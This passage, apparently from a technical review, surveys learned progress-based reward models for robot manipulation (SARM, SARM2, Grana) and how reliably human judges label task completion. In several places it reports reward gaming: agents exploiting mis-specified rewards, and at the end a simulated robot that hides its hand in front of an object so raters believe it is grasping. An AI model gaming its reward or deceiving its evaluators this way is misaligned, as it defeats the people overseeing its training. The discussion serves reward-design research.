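The second row makes the improvement from 8% to 83% less impressive. Keeping only the short demonstrations, which requires no labels, raised success to 58% when the shirt started flat. The remaining gap of three successes could easily be chance. The results from a crumpled shirt are much stronger evidence for weighting by SARM, because the simple filter never succeeded and the policy weighted by SARM succeeded eight times. Chen and colleagues suggest that choosing demonstrations by speed alone fails to emphasise those that show how to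 judge when a shirt is flat enough.

In the comparison with ReWiND, both policies used the same demonstrations and weighting method, so only the progress estimates differed. The policy with the better estimates did better from both starting positions.

None of these policies practised with SARM as its reward, so they could not have learned movements that SARM scores too highly. A separate experiment did use SARM's estimates as the reward, but for a much simpler task with two subtasks, in which a simulated arm had to pick up a cube.

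### A shared vocabulary of actions

SARM needs a new list, new labels and a newly trained subtask estimator for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the lists with 21 action primitives, basic actions such as picking up, placing, inserting, pressing and wrapping. In 200 hours of recordings from 100 tasks, these primitives accounted for more than 90% of the time. A 22nd category covers everything else. One network identifies the primitive from about the last six seconds of video, and a second uses that primitive and the task's name to estimate progress.

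The second network contains ten small expert networks and uses two of them at a time. It sorts the primitives into eight groups of similar movements, and each group has its own rule for choosing the experts. This is meant to stop what the network learns about wiping a board, for example, from interfering with what it learns about folding cloth.

The estimator identified the right primitive 85% of the time over ten tasks, with accuracy ranging from 98% for folding a T-shirt to 58% for putting away an umbrella. The T-shirt figure is less impressive because the vocabulary combines folding and flattening into one primitive. Under the short list, the two together took up 80% of the time in SARM's recordings, so always predicting "fold/flatten" would probably score well. Combining them also prevents the estimator from identifying when a shirt becomes flat enough to fold.

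A primitive is only part of the subtask status. A robot that clears ten plates from a table repeats "pick up" and "place" for each one, so the primitive doesn't show which plate the robot is on. The progress network has to infer the rest of the status from the images.

For its progress target, SARM2 uses the normalised time remaining:

$$r_t^{*}=-\frac{T-t}{T}=\frac{t}{T}-1$$

This target is the elapsed-time label minus 1. In the two demonstrations above, the flattened shirt would have targets of −0.8 and −0.2, so the inconsistency that SARM was designed to remove returns. Chen and colleagues found this target easier to adapt to robot attempts of different lengths.

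People then correct the model using the robot's own attempts. Someone divides about 100 attempts into segments and labels each segment "fast progress", "slow progress", "adjust" or "mistake", which takes two to three hours per task. The labeller can also use these labels to discourage a particular method. One robot learned to steady a whiteboard by its lower bar, which let the board tilt and spring back with every stroke. The board got cleaner, but the researchers labelled these segments "adjust", which earns no reward, and the trained robot stopped holding the board that way.

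On demonstrations of the ten tasks, SARM2 had a mean squared error of 0.020, which is 44% lower than ReWiND's 0.036. The 80% reduction in the paper's abstract is close to SARM2's reduction relative to the two general-purpose models in the comparison before any adaptation.

Unlike the T-shirt policies, the robots here practised with the learned reward. After three rounds, success at folding shorts rose from 7 to 12 out of 12 when the shorts started flat, and from 4 to 8 out of 12 when they started crumpled. Success at cleaning the whiteboard rose from 10 to 18 out of 20. Robots that received only a person's verdict at the end of each attempt finished with 7, 2 and 11 successes respectively on the same tests. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the remaining trouble with crumpled shorts to the reward model, which still can't reliably tell whether the cloth has become flatter after each attempt,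 even with labels from the robot's own attempts.

### Describing the subtasks in words

Grana still uses a separate list of subtasks for each task, but takes it as text. Cao and colleagues start from a pretrained vision-language model and train it on 200 mostly short tasks. For a new task, the user writes a description of each subtask in order. The model first selects the unfinished subtask from this list and then estimates how much of that subtask is complete. Because the descriptions are inputs, the user can change the list without replacing any part of the network.

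Whole-task progress is

$$\hat P=\frac{k+p}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of subtasks, $k$ is the number that come before the selected one, and $p$ is the progress within the selected one. For the model aeroplane, a robot halfway through the seventh of the nine subtasks has progress of 6.5/9, or about 0.72. Each subtask counts equally, however long it takes.

The model will sometimes select the wrong subtask, so Cao and colleagues also train it to limit the resulting error. If it selects a subtask that is already complete, the correct value of $p$ is 1, and if it selects one that hasn't started, the correct value is 0. Suppose the robot has inserted the screw halfway, so the correct result is 6.5/9, but the model selects the next subtask, tightening. With a $p$ of 0, the result is 7/9, half a subtask too high. If the model instead reported a $p$ of 0.5 because the screw is half inserted,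 the result would be 7.5/9, a full subtask too high.

Annotators mark the subtask boundaries and whether each subtask succeeded. They also label intervals where the work went badly as "suboptimal" or "regressed". "Suboptimal" means poor execution without a physical failure, such as holding the screw at the wrong angle. "Regressed" means that progress was lost, such as when the robot drops the screw. Anything unmarked counts as normal. Normal work counts for 20 times as much progress per second as suboptimal work, so if an insertion takes five normal seconds and five suboptimal ones, the normal seconds account for $100/105$, or about 95%, of its progress.

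Cao and colleagues work through a recording of the seventh subtask, in which the robot has to insert a screw. Six subtasks are already complete. The first attempt goes well for about 8.3 seconds, then the screw slips. The labelling rule has to decide how much progress the robot had made before the slip. In more than 20 trials, some with deliberate failures, the latest failures happened at just under 95% of the way through the insertion, and the fastest time to that point was about nine seconds. The rule therefore gives the interrupted attempt

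$$p=0.95\times\frac{8.33}{9}\approx0.88$$

Whole-task progress reaches 6.88/9, or 0.76, just before the slip. It then falls at once to 6/9 and stays there for 19 seconds while the robot picks up the drill, carries it to the empty hole, puts it back and reaches for the screw again. Progress climbs to 7/9 when the robot grasps the screw and inserts it.

Using boundaries alone, the labels would have risen steadily through the failure, while using quality marks alone would have dropped progress to zero at the slip, even though six subtasks were finished. Combining the two gives a sensible curve, but someone has to find suitable values for the 95% limit and the nine seconds. For screw insertion, that meant running a set of trials and making the robot fail in some of them.

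### What the labels cost

To measure the work involved, Cao and colleagues asked 12 annotators to label 100 trajectories in different ways. Two reviewers then checked whether each set of labels followed the instructions without needing correction.

| What annotators supplied | Labels accepted | Minutes per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
| Quality marks only | 90% | 1.4 |
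| Subtask boundaries only | 96% | 1.1 |
| Boundaries and quality marks | 90% | 1.5 |

Boundaries were the quickest to mark and needed the fewest corrections, which supports the idea that people can find the end of a subtask more easily than they can put a number on progress. Adding quality marks took about 24 seconds more per minute of video. However, annotators whose labels were accepted did not necessarily agree with each other, since two could place the end of an insertion several seconds apart and both follow the instructions.

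At 1.5 minutes of labelling per minute of video, 15 recordings of a four-minute assembly would take an hour and a half to label, and 100 would take ten hours. If SARM's annotators worked at the speed for labelling boundaries and their 700 demonstrations averaged two minutes, they would have needed about 26 hours. This is far less than the roughly 30,000 hours of video in the Playhouse experiment, but each of these labelling times covers a single task.

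The labels may be useful even without the rest of Grana. When the researchers retrained RoboMeter, a general-purpose robot reward model, on these labels, it became better at distinguishing good work from bad within a subtask. Given pairs of moments, it scored the better-executed one higher in 84% of pairs from the aeroplane task and 87% from a toy car task, compared with 69% and 45% for the published version. Those pairs included only 12 badly executed moments per task, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

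### Progress errors and the comparison with GPT-6

Cao and colleagues tested the models on five long assembly tasks. They trained each robot reward model further on 15 labelled recordings per task. They had GPT-6 Astra select a subtask from the same list and estimate its progress, without giving it any labelled recordings. The table gives the root mean squared error in subtasks, so 0.31 is about a third of a subtask.

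| Task | Subtasks (up to) | GPT-6 | SARM | SARM2 | RoboMeter | Grana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 3 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Fire engine | 9 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Aeroplane | 9 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Red car | 10 | 0.52 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Pupgo car | 18 | 1.81 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Grana had the lowest error on every task. On the aeroplane and the red car, it did better with 15 labelled recordings than the other robot models did with 100. But the correct answers in this test come from Grana's own labelling rule, so a low error shows only that a model reproduces that rule, including the equal value of every subtask and the immediate fall to zero after a slip. A person watching might give different numbers.

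Breaking the task into subtasks also helped a model that had none of Grana's earlier training. On the aeroplane task with 15 recordings, its error was 0.46 when it estimated whole-task progress directly and 0.38 when it selected a subtask first. Adding the training on short tasks lowered the error to 0.31.

GPT-6 benefited even more from the list. For the red car, its error fell from 1.58 when it estimated progress directly to 0.52 when it selected a subtask first. It selected the right subtask 87% of the time. Without any labelled recordings of the car, Grana selected the right one only 69% of the time, and its error was 1.38. GPT-6 was therefore better at assessing a long task that neither model had trained on. Combining GPT-6's selections with Grana's progress estimates gave an error of 0.49, so Grana was slightly better at estimating progress once the subtask had been selected. After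 training on 15 recordings of the car, Grana selected the right subtask 95% of the time.

GPT-6 took about 42 seconds to judge one moment, while Grana took 0.16 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Using GPT-6 to judge a 340-second recording once per second would cost about $38 and take almost four hours if the queries ran one after another. That might be acceptable for a few recordings, but it would be very slow for scoring thousands of attempts.

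### Policies trained with Grana

The first policy experiments used tasks for which Grana had received no labels. Robots learned from recorded attempts, with changes in Grana's progress estimate as the reward. They succeeded in 13 of 20 trials at inserting a star-shaped piece and 8 of 12 at moving a tube from a box to a rack. The best rival reward led to 10 successes at inserting the piece and 5 at moving the tube.

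For the aeroplane and the red car, Cao and colleagues used progress to weight what the robot imitated, much as SARM did. The starting policy had learned from 20 demonstrations and succeeded 25% of the time. They added 12 recordings, collected by running this policy with human corrections, and trained new policies with and without weighting. The weighted policies succeeded in 7 of 12 trials on each task, and the unweighted ones in 5. Weighting by SARM2 instead gave 4 successes with the aeroplane and 5 with the car.

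In a second round, they collected 12 successful attempts per task from the best policy so far and trained on these along with the original demonstrations. Scoring only the finished results would have rated all the new attempts the same, so it couldn't have identified the useful parts. Weighting now gave 9 successes with the aeroplane and 8 with the car, against 6 and 5 without it. All four gaps across the two rounds favour weighting, though each is only two or three trials. In total, there were 31 successes out of 48 with weighting and 21 out of 48 without.

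Grana can also help while the robot is working. In a tractor assembly task, it scored live camera images to detect when progress had stalled or the robot had skipped past an unfinished subtask, such as by reaching for the drill before fitting a wheel. In either case, the robot paused, generated four predicted videos of what it might do next and chose the one in which Grana estimated the most progress. The robot completed 9 of 10 tractors with this method and 2 of 10 without it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Grana's estimates and how much from giving the robot time to plan.

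A robot that uses a different skill for each subtask also needs a definite decision about when to move on. An estimate that insertion is 93% complete doesn't settle whether the robot should reach for the drill. *RoboCoach* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to estimate whether the current subtask is complete, with a separate completion threshold for each subtask and robot. An engineer can adjust these thresholds by checking them against recordings, without having to write a threshold for the shirt or the cup itself.

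### Fixed lists and steps that come undone

One objection to all these methods is that the user's list determines what counts as progress. SARM's annotators discarded any demonstration that lacked a listed step, so a robot that folded a shirt in the air would be doing something the model had never seen. Grana's numbers also depend directly on the choice of list. Its formula would put a flattened shirt at 3/5, or 0.6, on SARM's list of five subtasks, but at 2/8, or 0.25, on the list of eight, because folding makes up a larger share of the longer list.

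Cao and colleagues in effect reply that the method should work this way. They define progress as how much of the user's specified procedure is complete, and the user can specify a different one. This answers the complaint that the list is built into the network. But the labels used for further training have to follow the chosen list, so a user who changes it may need new labels. The robot also loses credit for a good method the user didn't think of.

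Another objection is that the formula records only how far along the list of subtasks the robot is, so it cannot show that an earlier subtask has come undone while later ones remain complete. Suppose the robot completes six of the nine subtasks, then knocks off a wing it fitted in the first. Five subtasks are still complete. If Grana selects the seventh subtask, progress is at least 6/9, as if the wing were still there. If it selects the first, progress can fall to zero. To get 5/9, it would have to select either the fifth subtask with full progress or the sixth with none, and neither is the subtask that needs repeating.

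Cao and colleagues don't defend their assumption that earlier subtasks stay complete, but it fits the failures they studied. SARM uses the same kind of list, but the problem hardly arises with a shirt, because crumpling it undoes the flattening and all the folds at once, so going back to an earlier position on the list is the right response. For the aeroplane, a model would need to judge each completed subtask separately, and annotators would have to mark when any of them came undone.

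## How much of the subtask structure people must supply

People supply almost no subtask structure when they give each attempt a single score, and a lot when they list the subtasks and mark where each one ends. The extra work is worthwhile if the scores leave undetermined something the agent needs. Whether they do depends mainly on which attempts people have scored.

### Two rewards that fit the same scores

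Suppose a judge has scored many aerobatic routines of only two kinds, giving 1 to a roll followed by a loop and 0 to a roll alone. One reward model gives 1 for every loop, and another gives 1 for a loop only if the pilot has already rolled. Both predict every score exactly, and more routines of the same two kinds would not distinguish them.

| Routine | In the data? | Every loop pays | A loop pays only after a roll |
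|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, loop | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Roll | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Roll, roll, loop | No | 1 | 1 |
| Loop | No | 1 | 0 |
| Loop, loop | No | 2 | 0 |

The first model gives a reward of 2 for two loops but only 1 for a roll and a loop. An agent trained on that reward, with time for only two manoeuvres, therefore skips the roll and flies two loops, which the judge would score 0.

One more attempt can decide between the two models if they predict different scores for it. If the pilot flies a loop without a roll and the judge gives it 0, the first model is wrong. Adding a second roll before the loop would not distinguish them, because both models predict 1. Even after a 0 for the loop without a roll, other explanations may remain, such as a model that rewards a loop after any earlier manoeuvre. Ruling that out would take a display of two loops.

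A boundary label and an ordering rule can together specify that the roll must come before the loop, without anyone flying the wrong routine. An annotator marks the time step at which the roll ends as "first subtask complete", and the engineer adds a rule, as in a reward machine, that the second subtask earns nothing until the first is complete. A loop without a roll then earns 0. The rule is essential because the label only records what happened. A classifier trained on frames labelled "roll" and "loop" has no examples of a loop without a roll, so it may well classify any loop as the second subtask.

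Longer tasks need more of these extra attempts. With nine subtasks, there are nine ways to leave out one step and eight ways to swap two neighbouring steps. If all 17 attempts fail, no single step can be skipped and no two neighbours can be swapped. Some of these attempts are physically impossible, such as tightening a screw before inserting it, but the agent can't exploit those either. The larger difficulty, as with the Key task, is that someone has to know the steps to notice which attempts are missing. Scoring whole trajectories therefore saves people from supplying structure only if the recordings happen to include these failed attempts.

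A program can help to choose which histories to ask about. In a second experiment by Shehab and colleagues, a robot carried goods from a pick-up point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. An expert's behaviour after histories of up to three steps was consistent with more than 150,000 reward machines. The program then asked about pairs of histories on which the remaining machines were most evenly divided. It found the right machine in all 15 trials by the time histories reached 12 steps, whereas asking about random pairs had ruled out little even at 20 steps. The answers came from an expert's policy, not a judge, but a program could similarly choose which attempts a judge should score, as Christiano and colleagues' program chose which clips people compared.

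### Dividing the credit for a complete routine

Another gap appears if the judge scores only complete routines. Suppose the reward is $c$ for the roll and $1-c$ for the loop. The total is 1 for any $c$, so we can't tell from the scores whether the roll is worth 0, 0.5 or 10. An agent that has to fly the whole routine does equally well with any of these values. But if the agent may land early and $c$ is 10, it gets a reward of 10 by landing after the roll and only 1 by finishing.

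Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave open, even in unlimited amounts. Moving credit between steps is an example of what they call potential shaping:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\Phi$ gives each state a number. Suppose the state records whether the aircraft has rolled, there is no discounting, and the true reward is 1 for the loop. If $\Phi$ is $c$ after the roll and 0 at the start and end, the reward for the roll rises by $c$ and the reward for the loop falls by $c$.

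Shaping never changes which policies are optimal, provided that $\Phi$ is 0 wherever an attempt can end. Landing after the roll ends the attempt, so a properly shaped reward subtracts the $c$ at that point, and a pilot who lands early gets no net reward. The reward model can't learn this subtraction from scores for complete routines, because none of them include an early landing. Adding a few scored attempts that stop after the roll would fix this.

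Skalse and colleagues proved that exact scores for every possible trajectory determine the reward function, except for potential-based shaping with $\Phi=0$ at the initial state and the rewards for transitions that no trajectory can reach. Neither exception harms an agent that trains in the same environment. In principle, then, scores for whole trajectories are enough, and people don't have to mark subtask boundaries.

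The conditions for this guarantee are demanding. The reward must be Markovian, so for ordered subtasks the state must already include the right memory, and learning that memory is much of the problem. The data must also cover every possible attempt. In the example with two kinds of routine, any reward for the loop without a roll fits the scores, as it would for an unreachable transition, but the agent can reach this loop.

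The table gives the corresponding results for comparisons. "Noisy" means that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Exact scores for whole attempts | How the credit is spread over time |
| Noisy comparisons of whole attempts | The same, plus a constant added to every return |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing about any possible transition |
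| Error-free comparisons of whole attempts | At least the spread of credit, the constant and the scale |

Noisy choices contain more information than perfect ones. If people choose one attempt over another 73% of the time, the percentage shows how much better it is. People who never make mistakes reveal only the order of the attempts, which isn't enough when results depend on chance. Suppose a pilot can fly a safe routine, or a risky one with an even chance of the best or worst result. If the worst result is worth 0 and the best is worth 10, the risky routine averages 5, so it is the better choice if the safe result is worth 1 but not if it is worth 9. Error-free comparisons of the three results would be identical in both cases. In practice, though, few people compare the same pair often enough to give a reliable percentage, and their mistakes may not follow the formula assumed for converting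 percentages into differences in value.

The result for fragments helps least with ordered subtasks, although it looks like the most promising way to avoid boundary labels. It depends on comparing pieces as short as a single transition, and a clip of a loop doesn't show whether a roll came first. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that demonstrations also leave the reward ambiguous, because several rewards typically fit an expert's behaviour, however much of it is observed.

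### Evidence from predicting judges' scores

The theory covers unlimited data and doesn't analyse boundary labels. The best evidence from limited data comes from action quality assessment, a field in which researchers train models to predict judges' scores from videos of sport. They usually measure success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when a model ranks the performances in the same order as the judges and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

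Xu, Rao and colleagues (2022) collected 3,000 competition dives with their official scores for *FineDiving*. Six annotators who knew the sport marked the frame where each step began and checked one another's work. This took about 120 hours, or 2.4 minutes per dive, and each dive lasts about four seconds. That is far slower than the 1.1 minutes per minute of video in Cao and colleagues' trial, but the 120 hours include finding each dive in the broadcast and identifying its type.

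Their full model predicts a dive's score by comparing the dive with an example whose score is known. It divides both dives into take-off, flight and entry, compares them step by step, and adds the average difference to the example's score:

$$\hat y=y_{\text{example}}+\tfrac13\,(d_{\text{take-off}}+d_{\text{flight}}+d_{\text{entry}})$$

If the example scored 60 and the differences are 3, −6 and 9, the prediction is 62. The model repeats this with ten examples and averages the predictions. The step labels train the part of the model that finds the boundaries between steps, so nobody has to mark them in a new dive.

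The researchers trained on three-quarters of the dives and tested on the rest. They tested each model with and without a code for the type of dive, which specifies the take-off, somersaults and twists. CoRe, an earlier model, also compares whole dives with examples but does not divide them into steps.

| Model | Uses step labels | Correlation, type not given | Correlation, type given |
|---|---|---|---|
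| Simple model | No | 0.850 | 0.858 |
| Simple model that also finds steps | Yes | 0.860 | 0.879 |
| CoRe | No | 0.863 | 0.906 |
| Full model | Yes | 0.893 | 0.920 |
| Full model with true boundaries at test time | Yes | 0.903 | 0.931 |

Adding the steps raised the correlation by 0.01 or 0.02 in the first two rows, which give the cleanest comparison. The full model beat CoRe by 0.03 without the dive type and by 0.01 with it, but those two networks also differ in other ways. Step labels therefore seem to help a little. Giving CoRe the dive type helped more, raising its correlation by 0.04, and requires only one code per recording. Part of that gain probably comes from the dive's difficulty, which depends on its type and affects the score.

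A later result on the same dives suggests that the labels may not be needed. In *Collaborative Weakly Supervised Video Correlation Learning for Procedure-Aware Instructional Video Analysis*, He, Liu and colleagues (2023) found the steps by comparing two videos of the same type of dive. Their program measures how similar each frame of one video is to each frame of the other. Because frames from the same step tend to look alike, the program cuts both videos into a chosen number of pieces so that matching pieces are as similar as possible. Nobody has to mark the boundaries between steps, but someone still has to give the type of dive.

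This method reached a correlation of 0.930 with three pieces and 0.936 with six. When He and colleagues reran the *FineDiving* model with its step labels, it also reached 0.930. They suggest that take-off, flight and entry may not be the best way to divide a dive for scoring. If so, a fixed list of steps can limit a model as well as help it.

The method without labels also found only rough boundaries between steps. Measured by overlap with the true steps, 94% of its divisions passed a lenient test but only 21% passed a strict one, compared with 93% and 53% for the model trained on labels. Some of that gap may come from regrouping six pieces into three for the comparison. Still, the method predicted scores at least as well without precise boundaries, which is reasonable evidence that labels aren't essential for this purpose. The difference of 0.006 is weak evidence that going without labels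 is better, because the two methods also differ in how they compare dives and the tables don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

He and colleagues also tested whether a program can detect if two videos show the same steps in the same order, a task closer to the roll and the loop. They measured the chance that a matching pair gets a smaller distance than a mismatched pair, so guessing scores 50%. Without step labels, their method scored 88% on each of two video collections, one of them of dives, using a different network for each. On a third collection, COIN-SV, it scored only 58%, and the best rival method, which had learned from written descriptions of the procedures, scored 60%. A program can therefore detect the order of steps without step labels in some kinds of video, but not reliably in all.

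*Learning Long-Range Action Representation by Two-Stream Mamba Pyramid Network* (2025) trains its model only on FineFS, a set of 1,604 skating videos, because FineFS gives the start, end and score of each technical element. Separate scores show how to divide the credit, so they would fix the value of $c$ for a roll and a loop. Other collections contain only scores for the whole routine. According to *MLCR* (2026), which describes a model for long performances, these include 1,000 videos of rhythmic gymnastics and 500 of figure skating. A researcher could measure how much accuracy the element labels add by training the same model on the FineFS totals alone.

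Even a very accurate score predictor may be unsafe as a reward, because competition videos contain few of the mistakes it would need to learn from. Every dive has a take-off, a flight and an entry in that order, and Xu and colleagues discarded the incomplete ones. A model could reach a correlation of 0.93 and still give a high score to someone who stepped off the board and entered the water neatly. No agent was trained on these models' predictions, so the correlations don't show whether an agent would learn to dive.

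### A fair test of the three kinds of label

An early experiment came closer to measuring how much structure helps an agent. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) had a person demonstrate a whole route-planning task once or a few times and mark some states that the agent had to pass through. The agent then attempted each part separately, and the person gave further demonstrations only of the parts where it failed. Pan and colleagues report that the agent reached expert-level performance with far fewer demonstrations than standard methods needed, and that this approach was more effective than having the person demonstrate the whole task again after each failure. But the reduction is in the number of demonstrations, not the person's total time, and a position on a map is much easier to mark than a finished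 roll.

A decisive experiment would give three groups of annotators the same task, recordings and number of hours. One group would score whole attempts, another would compare them, and the third would mark subtask boundaries. The researchers would train the same kind of reward model and agent on each set of labels. People who didn't know which labels each agent had learned from would then judge how well it did the task. The researchers would compare the three kinds of label by these judgements, not by how accurately each reward model predicted its own labels.

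Groups given equal hours would not produce equal numbers of labels. Suppose each group has ten hours and each attempt lasts two minutes. The first two rows of this table assume that people watch at normal speed and take ten seconds to answer. The third row uses Cao and colleagues' figure for marking boundaries.

| Judgement | Time for each | Number in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Score one attempt | 2 min 10 s | 277 |
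| Compare two attempts | 4 min 10 s | 144 |
| Mark the boundaries in one attempt | 2 min 12 s | 273 |

Marking subtask boundaries takes hardly more time than giving a score, because most of the time is spent watching. If the task has nine subtasks, people can give 277 scores or mark the end points of about 2,450 subtasks in the same ten hours. Comparisons are quick for a one-second clip of a backflip, but here they take longer than any other kind of judgement.

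The recordings would have to include attempts that skip, swap or undo a step, since otherwise the groups could teach the order only through the list. They should also include a good method that isn't on the list, such as folding the shirt in the air, because a fixed list may be a disadvantage in that case. The time an engineer spends writing the list should count towards the third group's hours. The test would be worth repeating with one hour and with a hundred, because a written order may matter most when there are few labels.

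A fourth group could split its hours between marking boundaries and scoring attempts. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either kind alone, whenever each resolves something the other does not. Boundary marks in ordinary recordings show what a finished step looks like, and scores for a few faulty attempts show which steps matter, so a mixture might well work better than any single kind of label.

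It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment. Skalse and colleagues left for future work the question of which data source is most efficient. Christiano and colleagues tested scores against comparisons, but they used oracle labels, which take no human time, and did not include boundary labels. Cao and colleagues timed several ways of labelling the same recordings, but they evaluated only the labels, not the robots trained on them.

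## How reliably people recognise completion

Scores, comparisons and boundary labels all rely on people recognising when a subtask is finished. Early and colleagues tested unreliable judgement only by swapping simulated scores at random. Psychologists have studied this ability by asking people to divide videos into events, and other researchers have checked the marks that sports judges give. Little of this work involves robots, but it suggests which mistakes to expect.

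### Where viewers see one event end

In the usual experiment, people watch a video and press a button whenever one meaningful unit of activity ends and another begins. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* describes a common way to measure their agreement. Researchers divide the video into one-second bins and find the proportion of viewers who pressed the button in each. They then correlate each viewer's presses with these proportions and rescale the result to between 0 and 1. The score measures agreement with other viewers, not accuracy, because nobody has a list of correct answers.

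People agree well on obvious boundaries. In *The limited reach of surprise*, at least 11 of 18 viewers marked each change of scene in a set of films, and no more than 4 marked any other moment. However, each new scene took place in a new location, which is a much stronger signal than a robot switching from flattening a shirt to folding it on the same table.

Viewers also miss some boundaries that most people notice. *Aging alters neural activity at event boundaries in the hippocampus* reports a test with 12 boundaries, chosen because at least half of an earlier group had marked them. Fourteen younger adults marked them 82% of the time, and 14 older adults 86% of the time. Overall agreement, measured as a correlation, was 0.73 among younger adults, 0.69 among older adults and 0.65 between the two groups. People who label robot recordings should do better, because they have a list of subtasks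 and can replay the video.

Live button presses also come late. *The Hippocampal Film Editor* subtracted 0.9 seconds from each press to allow for reaction time. A delay that long hardly matters when flattening a shirt takes a minute, but it is almost a quarter of a four-second dive.

### Coarse and fine steps

People differ more over how finely to divide an activity than over where the main divisions fall. In *Exogenous features versus prior experiences modulate different subregions of the right IPL*, viewers of one film pressed a button to mark boundaries 140 times on average, with a standard deviation of 34 (24% of the average). They detected an average of 76 boundaries that the researchers had defined in advance, with a standard deviation of 11 (14% of the average).

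Experimenters can use a practice video to reduce differences in how finely people divide an activity. In *Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity*, participants practised on a video of a person building a toy boat, and anyone who divided the video fewer than three times had to watch it again and find more units. A list of subtasks reduces these differences more directly because it specifies which boundaries annotators should look for.

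The boundaries people mark between large units of an activity also line up in time with those marked between small units. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* describes earlier research that found this when one group of viewers marked large units and another marked small ones. An engineer with labels for four separate folds can therefore probably merge them into "fold the shirt" without asking for new labels.

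That alignment doesn't show that people agree equally well on large and small units. Comparing raw agreement would be misleading, because marks match by chance more often when units are small. Suppose two people mark a five-minute video, and marks within two seconds of each other count as matching. If one person has marked 10 well-spaced boundaries, a press at a random moment has a 13% chance of matching one. With 60 boundaries, one every five seconds, the chance is 80%. Labels for small units can therefore look reliable even if an annotator is barely watching.

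Viewers can also infer the purpose of the steps. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, showed 29 adults the paths of workers collecting items in a simulated warehouse. After watching eight paths for one job, participants had to work out which items the job required. When workers repeatedly took a detour to reach an item, participants concluded that the job required it. A model that assumes workers plan efficiently predicted the share of participants who chose each list of items, with a correlation of 0.973.

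Viewers can reasonably assume that a skilled worker acts efficiently. But a robot early in training makes detours by accident, so a viewer who assumes it has a plan may credit it with steps it never attempted.

### Bias among gymnastics judges

Some gymnastics judges favour athletes from their own country, despite having training and a detailed rulebook. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle* (2018) estimated the size of this bias. In men's artistic gymnastics, the average bias was 0.71 for South Korean judges and −0.12 for Dutch judges on the study's scale, where a positive figure means favouring compatriots. These averages are a poor guide to any particular judge, since both countries had good and bad ones. Some judges had a bias two to three times as large as the normal variability of judging errors in their discipline.

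A panel reduces the effect of one biased judge but doesn't remove it. Suppose five judges make independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them also adds 2.5 to a compatriot's score. The bias raises the panel's average by 0.5, which is more than the 0.45 standard deviation of the random error in that average. Taking the median would reduce this effect. When one person labels each robot attempt, as in Merk and colleagues' drone experiment, the reward model learns from labels that carry that person's full bias.

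Nationality won't affect how people judge a folded shirt, but other irrelevant knowledge could. *Judging the Judges* (2018) cites research on a reputation bias in figure skating. Similarly, someone who knows that an attempt came from the newest policy might judge it more leniently, so hiding which policy produced each recording is sensible. However, the gymnastics figures are about scores and don't show how often judges are wrong about whether an element is complete.

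### Scores given after the event

A score for a whole attempt also depends on how the judge remembers it. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes one of the founding experiments, in which people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. Most later chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it involved more pain in total.

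*From Experience to Memory* describes a 1993 experiment that is closer to scoring a recording. People watched film clips and moved a slider to show how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, then rated each clip as a whole. The most extreme slider rating and the final one best predicted the overall rating. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average rating during a demanding mental task also helped predict later ratings, but the total did not.

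That last result matters because a return is a total. Suppose a judge has the following impressions at four moments of two gymnastics routines. The peak-end score is the average of the highest impression and the last.

| Routine | Impressions | Sum | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Uneven | 1, 1, 6, 5 | 13 | 5.5 |

The steady routine has the higher sum, but a judge who follows the peak-end rule gives the uneven one the higher score.

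A reward model with a memory could fit these scores exactly. Its hidden state would store the highest impression so far and the latest one, and each reward would be the change in their average. For the uneven routine, the rewards would be 1, 0, 5 and −0.5, which add up to 5.5. An agent could then neglect most of the routine and still score well, as long as it had one excellent moment and a good finish. Comparing the predicted scores with the judge's would not reveal the problem, because they would match.

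It is uncertain how strongly the rule applies to judging a robot, because the experiments asked people about their own pain, effort or feelings, not about someone else's performance. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites surveys in which people's ratings of a whole day followed the duration-weighted average of their feelings and depended little on how the day ended. It also cites evidence that the peak and the end matter more shortly after an experience, which is when a rater would normally give a score. Researchers could test how strongly the rule applies to robots by having the same people judge each moment as they watch and then score the whole attempt.

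People can also remember steps they didn't see. *How does it end?* reports that people who watched summaries made from the ends of events were more likely to falsely recognise parts of the activity that they hadn't seen. Someone who watches a recording of a robot finishing the installation of an electrical socket might therefore remember a power test that the recording didn't include.

### A hand in front of a ball

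Even a rater with a perfect memory can misjudge whether a subtask is complete if the recording doesn't show enough. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced Christiano and colleagues' method, describes a simulated robot that people were teaching to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that in the flat image it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

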